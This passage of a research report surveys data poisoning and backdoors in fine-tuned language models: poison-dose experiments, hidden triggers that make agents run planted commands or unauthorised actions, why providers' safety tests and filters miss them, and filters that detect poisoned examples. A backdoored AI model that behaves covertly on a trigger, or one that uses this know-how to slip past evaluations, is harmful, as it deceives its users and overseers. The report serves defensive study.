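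Souly and colleagues point out that their own results are consistent with larger models being easier to poison. Their larger models trained on far more clean text, yet the same 250 documents worked. If clean text weakens the poison even slightly, the larger models must have been somewhat easier to poison. *MetaBackdoor* found success rates near 100% at every model size it tested, so its results can't show whether size matters.

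Attack success rose most steeply with model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then gave the models several rounds of clean training. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. All three models are small, but apart from the Gemma-2 results, these experiments give no evidence that choosing a larger model protects a customer.

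### Behaviours that need more poison

Writing gibberish, switching to German and agreeing to a request are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data, and the experiments on agents suggest that it does. Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison share for their 4-billion-parameter model, using the less effective trigger. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at a share of 0.1%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% share amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison is rough because the gibberish models were tested directly after pretraining, while the agents went through clean training between poisoning and testing. Hu and colleagues also ran each of the lower shares only once.

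In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in fine-tuning. Their backdoor makes an agent add an unauthorised action to its normal work once the date reaches a chosen year. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, going through the data twice in each run. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above. This threshold is 15 to 20 times Tan and colleagues' 50.

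Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor installs and that a larger clean dataset gives no protection. Their data supports the first claim better than the second. The largest clean dataset had 3,181 examples, so a run with 750 poisoned examples had a poison share of at least 19%. Every run with a share below 15% had fewer than 600 poisoned examples, too few to install the backdoor whatever the share. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 clean ones, as much smaller numbers of poisoned examples did for simpler backdoors in Souly and colleagues' work.

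Chance also has a large effect near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed. The backdoor's success rate was 23% in one model, 89% in another, and nearly 100% in the other two. A backdoor's failure in a single training run is therefore poor evidence that the same amount of poisoned data is safe. The final training loss was almost identical in all four models, so a customer could not have told them apart by watching the loss curve.

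Some backdoors work only in situations like those in the training data. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested coding agents based on two small Qwen models. At poison shares of up to 10%, the backdoor had some success in familiar settings but none in unfamiliar ones, and higher shares helped it work in unfamiliar settings too. If the datasets were all the same size, the number of poisoned examples rose along with the share, and either could explain the change. Either way, a test that closely resembles the training data will understate how much poisoned data an attacker needs when they cannot control where the model is used.

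### When the share matters

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of poison, a faint bias with no trigger, and found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the count, since 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The missing trigger may explain the difference. In the capital-cities example, a model that ignored the trigger phrase did best by giving the planted answer a probability of 1/8, the same as the poison share. Without a trigger, training should settle near a similar compromise, so doubling both the poisoned and the clean examples should change nothing, while adding only clean examples should weaken the behaviour. When a trigger marks the poisoned inputs, clean examples do little to counteract the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, and that link strengthens with every poisoned example.

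A simplified calculation that ignores the clean examples also produces a threshold. Let t be the probability of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. Each poisoned example raises the behaviour's score in proportion to 1 − t. If t starts at 1% and an example can raise the score by at most an arbitrary 0.2, t reaches 50% after about 28 examples and 90% after about 79. Early examples raise the score by nearly the full 0.2, but t hardly changes until the score nears zero. Halving the maximum increase doubles both counts. In the real experiments, the learning rate had a weaker effect than in this calculation, and dataset size had a small effect instead of none, so the calculation explains only the general pattern. None of these studies tests the explanation directly. A good test would use one planted behaviour and vary the number and share of poisoned examples separately, with and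 without a trigger.

The type of clean data matters too. In the Llama experiments, most of the additional clean examples were ordinary instructions unrelated to the backdoor, while the number of clean examples of refusing harmful requests rose in step with the number of poisoned examples. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but they did not test a large surplus of closely related clean examples.

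Closely related clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor on its own but does so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples lack the trigger, so they show that the planted behaviour depends on it. If every example contained the trigger, nothing in the data would show this. In this case, lowering the share of poisoned examples while keeping their number fixed makes the backdoor work better.

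A model trained on too few clean examples can misbehave even without the trigger. Among the models in Pallakonda and colleagues' study that had learned the unauthorised action, those trained with only 795 clean examples typically performed it on 94% of prompts without the trigger. With about 2,000 or more clean examples, the figure was 0.5% or less. Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, with the number of poisoned examples fixed, cut harmful answers without the trigger from about 15% to almost none. The number of poisoned examples may therefore determine whether the model learns the behaviour, but an attacker also needs enough clean examples to keep it hidden.

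No single rule is likely to cover all kinds of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also argues, for pretraining, that the effect of poison scales differently under different conditions. The number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their share when the behaviour is simple, the trigger is distinct, and the poison is shuffled evenly into mostly unrelated data. The share becomes more important when clean and poisoned examples pair the same inputs with conflicting responses, and possibly when the behaviour has to carry over to unfamiliar settings.

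### Proprietary models without a dose curve

These researchers varied the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size separately on only one proprietary model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its parameter count is not public, and the open models in the comparable fine-tuning experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. The evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples works in a large hosted model therefore comes from one obsolete system.

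Bowen and colleagues tested their year-based backdoor on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, with up to 100 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and five passes through the data. Only GPT-4o mini learned it, to a moderate degree and with 100 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch languages from fewer examples in a single pass, so the difficulty of the behaviour probably matters in proprietary models as well. The researchers tested only one dataset size and no more than 100 poisoned examples, so it is unclear whether the other models would have learned the backdoor from 200 or 2,000.

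The experiments with insecure code and the Hitler persona showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can both learn triggered behaviour, but they did not measure the smallest dose of poisoned examples that works. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their other kind of poison, but compared the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples only on an open model. None of the dose experiments covers a proprietary model from Anthropic or Google, or an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1.

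OpenAI's fine-tuning service will soon close to new jobs, so outside researchers have little time left to measure how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires. A provider could run this test on its own current models at any time. It could use a harmless behaviour, such as switching languages, and vary the number of poisoned examples and the dataset size, with enough repeated runs to average out chance. Until a provider publishes such results, customers cannot know whether the threshold for the model they are tuning is closer to 50 examples or to 1,000.

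## What providers check and whom they let fine-tune

Customers who do not know how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor their model have to rely on the provider's checks. The safety checks described in the tuning guides from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google look for harmful content, and none of the guides describes a test for backdoors. Fewer customers can now start a fine-tuning job, because OpenAI is winding down its service and Anthropic's Claude closed to new tuning in March 2026.

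### What the guides disclose

Amazon sells tuning through Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains Bedrock's checks. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives Google's instructions. The table compares these two services with OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

| Provider | Before training | After training | What blocks a job or model | What the provider does not disclose |
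|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rejects some files as unsafe, according to customers | Tests the model in 13 categories of harm | Too many failures in any one category | Test questions, thresholds, reasons for rejecting a file |
| Microsoft | Screens the data for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content | Simulates conversations and looks for the same four kinds | Data above a set severity, or too many harmful answers | The severity level, the acceptable rate, how it writes the conversations |
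| AWS | No screening of text described | Runs automated tests on the model's responses | Responses that conflict with the model maker's terms or policies | Test questions, categories, thresholds |
| Google Cloud | No safety screening described | Offers an optional evaluation that the customer sets up | No safety grounds described | Whether it screens jobs for safety at all |

OpenAI's 13 categories include instructions for self-harm, help with illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive personal data and advice that breaks the company's policies. The list is broader than Microsoft's, but OpenAI still tells customers to run their own evaluations. OpenAI does not disclose whether its test includes the customer's system message. This matters because some of Egler and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave harmful answers mainly when a particular system message was present.

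The evidence that OpenAI also screens training files comes from customers' complaints. In a thread on the company's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that the service rejected clean files as unsafe without explanation. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini on requests for data analysis. The tuned model passed the safety tests the first time but failed them later, with the same data and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. These complaints suggest that the checks sometimes block legitimate jobs and can give different results for the same data, though two complaints are too few to establish an error rate.

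Microsoft's guide was written when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were its most advanced tunable models, so some details may have changed. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check. This is fair to honest customers, but it also makes repeated attempts cheap, so a provider has reason to look at accounts that fail repeatedly. The evaluation does not store the training data, so if a backdoor were discovered months later, the evaluation's records would not help an investigator find its source.

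At Bedrock, the customer may have to pay for a failed job. AWS mentions these tests only in connection with the terms of outside model makers, so it is unclear whether the tests also apply to Amazon's own Nova models. AWS may also run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories of harm) on the prompts and answers of tuned models in use. If the classifiers point to a violation, AWS may ask the account holder to explain and suspend the account if they do not respond. No human reviews the prompts or answers. Bedrock does not store them either, so an investigator would need the customer's own logs to search old requests for a trigger.

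Customers choose what Google's automatic evaluation scores, and the example in the instructions is fluency. A separate Google Cloud overview covers dataset limits, evaluation and pricing but doesn't mention safety screening, though Google may well screen jobs without describing it there. According to the overview, customers can tune a Gemini 2.5 model on up to 10 million text examples. Fifty poisoned examples would be 0.0005% of a dataset that large, and nobody could read the whole file to find them.

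Providers have a defensible reason for all this secrecy, since an attacker who knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. But a provider could publish how many malicious jobs its checks catch and how many legitimate ones they block without revealing the questions. None of the four guides includes either figure.

### Which checks could reveal a backdoor

Data screening has an advantage over every test of the finished model because the poisoned examples are in the file. A classifier can flag a dangerous answer even if it doesn't detect the trigger in the words before it. But it catches only answers that are visibly harmful. Insecure code falls outside Microsoft's four kinds of content, and Tan and colleagues' poisoned examples contained only harmless answers.

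Testing the tuned model with a fixed set of harmful questions usually fails to detect a backdoor because the questions almost never contain the trigger. A pass threshold makes the problem worse. The real thresholds are secret, but suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks the model if more than five answers are harmful. Even if the backdoor works every time, at least six of the questions must contain the trigger before the model fails. If the trigger turns up by chance in one question out of 10,000, the probability of that is about one in a quadrillion. Providers need some tolerance because even a sound model occasionally gives a bad answer, but the same tolerance lets through a model deliberately trained to fail only rarely.

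A fixed test can still catch a badly made backdoor. If the attacker supplies too few clean examples, the model may give harmful answers even without the trigger, and it would then fail an ordinary safety test and be blocked. A test is also more likely to include the trigger by chance if the trigger is common in everyday messages, such as an angry tone. Microsoft's simulated conversations might include such a trigger more often than single questions would, depending on how varied the conversations are.

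A provider could improve its odds of catching a backdoor by taking test inputs from the customer's own training file. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. On average it would include only two or three, which would again be too few to put the model below a pass threshold. The provider would have to compare each answer with the base model's and examine the ones that differ for no good reason. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent can make this comparison because it has access to the training data and both models. None of the four guides describes anything similar.

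The classifiers that AWS may run on live traffic do not have to guess the trigger, because when somebody uses the backdoor, the request contains the trigger and the answer contains the planted behaviour. But they can react only after that behaviour has started, and only if the answer belongs to a category they can detect.

Official guidance covers more of the problem than these checks do, but in general terms. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers to record where their data came from, vet suppliers, track changes to datasets, monitor the training loss and test models with simulated attacks. Monitoring the loss is of little use here, because backdoors rarely affect it noticeably. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning,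 published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, treats backdoor poisoning as a separate category. Its countermeasures include cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting trained models. Customers of a hosted service can vet suppliers, but only the provider can inspect the model's weights. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a detection rate for tuning services to meet.

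### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On July 2, 2026, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers will lose it.

Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027. A customer who starts a job to tune one of these on the last possible day will have the resulting model for about a week. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but that customers cannot tune it through this service because OpenAI is adding no new models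 during the wind-down.

Sawers also quotes the reasons OpenAI gave developers by email. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. Neither the quoted passages nor the published timetable mentions poisoning or any other security concern. Some customers suspect other motives, but they offer no evidence. One, in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wonders whether OpenAI wants to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, thinks it is short of processors. The stated reason is plausible on its own, since a customer who can get the right format from a prompt has little reason to pay for training.

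### What customers can still tune in December 2026

On OpenAI's platform, active customers can still tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions shut down on that date. It is unclear whether GPT-4o can still be tuned there. Microsoft expected to be the only company offering to tune it from April 2026, and a developer in the wind-down thread wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were still open to supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader written by the customer scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini for this method, and according to the same thread, that model was due to shut down in 2026.

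Microsoft sets its own dates for fine-tuning OpenAI's models. It gave existing tuning customers until at least the end of September to train new versions of GPT-4o, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the blog for Foundry, its AI platform. New customers had to join by March 31. Customers could tune the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until Microsoft retired each base model, and could run their tuned versions for another year. That schedule is from February 2026, and Microsoft may have changed it since. To fine-tune, customers need an Azure cloud subscription, which anyone can create for free.

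Customers can no longer fine-tune Claude on Bedrock, which was the only managed service that could tune Claude models when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the feature. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku became a "Legacy" model on March 10, 2026, in the one US region where AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists it as tunable. Legacy models accept no new tuning jobs, and AWS retired the model in that region on September 10. Sawers still counted Bedrock among the alternatives to OpenAI in May 2026, after the model had become Legacy.

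The same comparison shows that AWS has retired each of the seven Llama models in the table or moved it to Legacy status. That leaves only Amazon's own text models: Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro.

Google's tuning instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as their example, so customers could tune at least that model in mid-2026. Customers could also tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one of them, in the forum thread *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, cites October 17, 2026 as its listed shutdown date. That customer ran a commercial service on tuned versions of the model and asked whether they would stop working the same day.

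| Service | Proprietary text models open to new jobs | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o doubtful | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until Microsoft retires them; GPT-4o possibly | Azure subscribers; for GPT-4o, existing tuning customers only |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro | AWS customers |
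| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, possibly others | Google Cloud customers |
| Claude, on any service | None found | Nobody through Bedrock, formerly the only managed option |

Private contracts could add to this list. OpenAI's timetable applies to self-serve tuning and does not rule out tuning for selected customers by agreement. AWS also allows private arrangements with a model's maker after the model's public retirement date.

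### What restricted access gains

A provider that offers fine-tuning only to existing customers knows more about each of them, because it has their billing records, earlier tuning jobs and usage history. It can ask why a company that has always tuned for customer service suddenly uploads something else. An attacker can no longer open a new account for a single job and then abandon it. The owner of an established account also has more to lose than the owner of a new one, and so has more reason to follow the provider's rules.

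OpenAI's rules select customers by past use, which is a weak substitute for checking who they are. An organisation that has run a tuned model in the last 60 days is active, but it may not be honest. For stronger assurance, a provider could confirm the organisation's legal identity and ask what the tuned model is for and who supplied the training data. This information would be most useful against an account holder who plants a backdoor in an application for the public, because victims and investigators would know whom to hold responsible.

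These checks would do much less to stop a dishonest data supplier. The travel company that buys poisoned examples from a contractor is a real business with a clean record, so it would pass any identity check and answer truthfully about its purpose. Only the question about data sources might help, if the provider or the customer then looked more closely at the contractor's batch.

A provider with fewer fine-tuning jobs can review them more thoroughly. Suppose it audits 10,000 jobs a month with a false positive rate of 1%. If nearly all the jobs are legitimate, it has about 100 false alarms to investigate. With 500 jobs it has about five, and a specialist could spend a day on each. Having fewer jobs does not improve the audit's detection rate, but it lets the provider use a slower and more expensive audit. None of the four companies has published how many tuning jobs it handles or how many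 it reviews by hand, so the actual reduction in review work is unknown.

Models that are already tuned stay available after a service closes to new fine-tuning jobs. A backdoor planted on OpenAI's service before January 6 remains usable until the base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 is only days after that date. On Microsoft's schedule, a GPT-4.1 model tuned on the last day could run for another year. A provider that stops accepting jobs therefore still has reason to audit the models it already hosts.

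### What it costs

Some customers lose a product they cannot easily rebuild. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters reports that a prompt and retrieved documents cannot keep a personality consistent. In Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, an executive credits customised Claude models with a 73% increase in positive feedback on responses and a 37% improvement in performance measures for telecommunications tasks. Those figures come from a promotional announcement about a now-obsolete model, and a newer model with a good prompt might match them. OpenAI's argument is probably right for customers who mainly wanted a particular format, but weaker for those who wanted a style or judgement that is hard to put into instructions.

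Customers who can switch from fine-tuning to prompting gain a security benefit that OpenAI did not mention, because a reviewer can read a system message but not a rule hidden in the model's weights.

Outside research loses more, because the published experiments on insecure code, the Hitler persona and accidental triggers in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 all depended on OpenAI's service. Independent researchers will be unable to repeat them through self-serve tuning after January 6, or to query the existing tuned models after January 14. Anyone who develops a better test for backdoors will have no standard way to try it on the models where earlier work found them. Gemini and Nova remain open to tuning, but much less has been published about either. OpenAI could limit the loss by continuing to give vetted researchers access, as it did for Dubiński and colleagues.

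Customers may also move to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cloud companies have made this easier. AWS announced hosted tuning for models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 14B in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Google's own Gemma 4. The cloud company still runs the training in these cases, so it could check the job.

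Tinker, a tuning service from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. When it launched in October 2025, it offered open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Customers write the training procedure, the company runs it on its machines, and customers can download the trained weights. A malicious customer can therefore alter the procedure as well as the data, so the division between data poisoning and model poisoning no longer protects anyone. A test before deployment also matters less when the customer can run the model elsewhere. However, an honest customer can search the weights for a backdoor with methods such as Khilar's.

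Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argued in the GPT-3.5 period that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Withdrawing the services reverses this for the closed models, but the overall effect depends on where the customers go. If most of them switch to prompts, there will be fewer places to hide a backdoor. If they tune open-weight models on their own machines, they will have to screen the data and test the result themselves, because no provider will. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss, who works for a company that makes AI monitoring tools, as seeing such a split, with a few companies training models more than ever and everyone else working on prompts and tools. Neither Sawers nor Voss says how many former tuning customers have taken each route.

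## Vetting the uploaded data

A provider can search the uploaded file for poisoned examples before training starts, and a customer who bought the data can search it even earlier. Most filters classify examples individually, so their detection rate is the percentage of poisoned examples they flag, and their false positive rate is the percentage of clean examples they flag.

A filter can miss some poisoned examples and still prevent the backdoor if too few remain. Suppose it catches 90% of them. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, 10 remain, and the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives a backdoor success rate of about 11%. If the dataset contains 1,000 poisoned ones, 100 remain and the predicted rate is 86%.

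### Sampling or reading everything

The simplest way to vet a dataset is to read some of it. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads 100 at random. Each one has a 99.9% chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned example is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. The table shows how this chance changes with dataset size when the number of poisoned examples stays at 100.

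| Examples in total | Chance that a sample of 100 includes poison | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 64% | 294 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 2,950 |

If the dataset contains 100 poisoned examples, the reviewer has to read about 3% of it, whatever its size. If it contains 50, the reviewer has to read nearly 6%. For simple backdoors, the attacker needs hardly any more poisoned examples for a large dataset than for a small one, so the reviewer has to read more as the dataset grows, while the attacker's work barely increases.

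A reviewer may also fail to recognise a poisoned example. A sample of 2,950 would contain about three poisoned examples on average, and three answers that name the wrong capital city look like ordinary mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of noticing at least one falls from 95% to 77%.

Reading every example avoids the risk that a random sample misses the poisoned ones, but at 20 seconds each, a person would need more than 550 hours to read 100,000. In practice, a program has to check most of the examples. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will wrongly flag about 1,000 clean examples, along with at most 100 poisoned ones. A provider that only wants clean training data can delete everything flagged and lose 1% of the good examples. Finding out whether somebody attacked the job is harder, because nearly every clean dataset of this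 size will contain flagged examples too.

### Filters that judge one example at a time

Content filters like Microsoft's flag only visibly harmful text, so they miss poison such as a wrong capital city. ONION, an older method, looks for the trigger instead. It removes each word of an input in turn and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to check whether the rest becomes more probable. If it does, ONION treats the removed word as a possible trigger, because a rare word in an odd place makes a sentence less probable. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ONION on two translation datasets and one of questions and answers. ONION flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, but also 59% to 85% of the clean ones, apparently because most ordinary sentences contain a word that GPT-2 rates as slightly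 improbable.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested ONION on a backdoor triggered by writing style. The attack still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time because no single word revealed the trigger.

Providers can also rewrite every input to try to destroy the trigger. Chen and colleagues used machine translation to put the inputs into another language and back. The attack success rate after training was still between 58% and 99%, and the models' own translations became considerably worse. The rewriting left the planted answers in place, so a model could still learn to connect them with whatever the rewritten inputs had in common.

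An AI judge can apply broader standards than a fixed list of harms. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of such a judge on 5,040 ordinary examples from a mathematics dataset and 100 poisoned ones. The judge assessed whether each answer fitted the task, responded to the question, and respected safety and privacy. The researchers also tried three anomaly detectors, set to flag the most unusual 2% of texts.

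One of the anomaly detectors, applied to the answers alone, did best but still missed most of the poison. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the percentage of flags that are correct, was 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. If it flagged about 100 examples, roughly 38 of them were poisoned. The poison in this study was designed to make a model reveal proprietary training data, so the rates for other backdoors may differ, but the results are a reason not to rely on a judge that sees one example at a time.

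### Comparing word counts

A trigger word that looks ordinary in one example may still be suspiciously common in examples with a particular answer. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) based an early defence on this in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. Their models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The poison was a neutral word added to some positive reviews, which taught the models to call any review with that word positive.

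The defence counts how often each word appears with each answer, leaving out common words such as "and". For a word w and a suspected target answer, it computes

score(w) = log [ P(w | target answer) / P(w | other answers) ]

A word that is equally common with both answers scores zero. The defence takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100, and inserts each into reviews with the opposite answer. A word that makes the tuned model change its answer on most of those reviews is probably a trigger. The defence produces a short list of suspect words and a measure of how well each one works.

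When 5% of the positive reviews were poisoned, the trigger scored 2.71 and the next word 2.34. If the score uses a natural logarithm, the trigger was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. The second step separated the two more clearly, because the trigger changed far more answers than any other candidate. The trigger also stood out statistically when 1% or 3% of the reviews were poisoned. Raghuram and colleagues found no false alarms when they checked the other answer as a possible target. Detecting poison that also changed the answers required a lower cutoff, which meant testing more candidates.

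These results are from 2024, and the main experiments used models with 80 million parameters. Raghuram and colleagues do not give a false positive rate across many clean datasets. The method needs no outside reference data, because it compares one part of the uploaded file with another, but it does need a small set of possible answers. The travel company's assistant writes a different paragraph for each client, so its examples do not fall into two groups that a program could compare. A trigger based on tone or subject may also have no characteristic word.

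Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to free-form answers by counting words in the answers instead of the inputs. Their method, RFTC, uses a small reference model to answer every input in the dataset. It splits each training answer into sentences and counts the two-word sequences each sentence shares with the reference model's answer. It flags the example as suspicious if any sentence shares very few. In one set of tests, this first step caught nearly all the poisoned examples but also flagged 11% to 15% of the clean ones, usually because the reference model had worded its answer differently.

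The second step groups the suspicious answers by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that few other answers use. Poisoned answers that share a planted sentence form tight groups while clean answers are scattered, so RFTC keeps the loosest group and discards the rest. In the main tests, it detected 96% to nearly 100% of the poisoned answers with a false positive rate of 0.0%, and the backdoors no longer worked in models trained on the remaining data.

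The results were worse in two other tests. When 1% of 10,000 translation examples contained a rare-word trigger, RFTC detected only 65% of the poisoned examples, which would leave about 35. Souly and colleagues' equation gives an attack success rate of roughly 80% for that number, although it describes a different backdoor. On datasets with no poison, RFTC discarded 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples, probably because it treats every group except the loosest as poisoned, even if none is.

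The method also relies on the poisoned answers resembling each other. In these tests, they all contained the same kind of planted text. A backdoor whose wrong answers vary, such as one that agrees with whatever capital city the user suggests, would leave much weaker traces in the vocabulary.

### Clustering and gradients

Two texts can share few words and still have a similar effect on a model. Some filters therefore compare the numbers that a model computes from each example. CUBE groups examples whose internal representations in the model are close together. GraCeFul sorts examples into two groups by their gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights, and treats the smaller group as poisoned.

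In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CUBE detected at least 98% of the poison and GraCeFul detected between 89% and 100%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GraCeFul detected between 34% and 100%, which they attribute to its assumption that there is only one trigger and its sensitivity to noise. The same filter's detection rate can evidently vary widely between datasets.

GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' own method, scores each example separately instead of grouping them. It takes the example's gradient for the model's output layer, the part that turns internal activations into probabilities for the next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. GradSentry keeps an eighth of its rows and columns and finds the 16 strongest directions in what remains. If σ<sub>j</sub> is the strength of direction j and p<sub>j</sub> is its share of the total strength, the score is

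H = −(1 / log 16) × Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> log p<sub>j</sub>

The score is close to 0 when one direction dominates and reaches 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. They suggest that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the planted answer, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes every example above the gap. If it finds no gap, it uses a cutoff of 0.7.

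GradSentry detected every poisoned example in four question-answering datasets, with four kinds of trigger and poison shares from 1% to 90%. It also detected every one when the attacker knew how the method worked. The next table gives the percentage of examples that each filter wrongly flagged in unpoisoned datasets.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
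| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Average | 26.6% | 20.6% | 2.8% |

Even the average of 2.8% would mean 2,800 false alarms in a clean dataset of 100,000. The best cutoff also varied between models, from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a provider would have to calibrate the filter for its own model.

A more basic reason for caution about the perfect detection rate is that every attack in these tests added the same misleading sentence to the answer. The gradient has one term for each token, so a longer answer's gradient can spread over more directions, and answers in question-answering datasets of this kind tend to be short. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting the extra sentence. These tests do not show whether it would detect a planted answer as short and natural as the genuine one.

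GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it could process 100,000 examples in 30 to 90 minutes. A larger model would take longer, but a provider could clearly still check whole datasets. Poisoned examples scored higher in all seven open models that Zhao and colleagues tried, so a customer could probably run the filter on one of those before uploading the file.

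### AI judges that read many examples together

An answer that looks like a mistake on its own may look deliberate next to ten others like it. An AI model can read examples in batches and report what they have in common. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that covers every line of the dataset by having other models summarise each chunk and then summarise the summaries.

A low poison count rarely produces a visible pattern within one chunk. Suppose a program shuffles 100,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, into 1,000 chunks of 100. Only about five chunks would contain two or more poisoned examples. In the other chunks that contain poison, the judge model gets a single odd answer among 99 normal ones and may leave it out of the summary. The final summary can then miss the poison even though a model has read every line.

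A provider could put examples with similar wording or gradients in the same chunk before the judge reads them. The clustering would only have to group enough poisoned examples together for the judge to see what they share. It would not have to be accurate enough for automatic deletion, since the judge could dismiss groups that have an innocent explanation, such as 200 near-identical answers about baggage allowances uploaded by a travel company.

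### Predicting what the data will teach

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and some of its tools can help predict the effect of training data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied them to preference data, which gives two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activations into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a refusal or a religious text.

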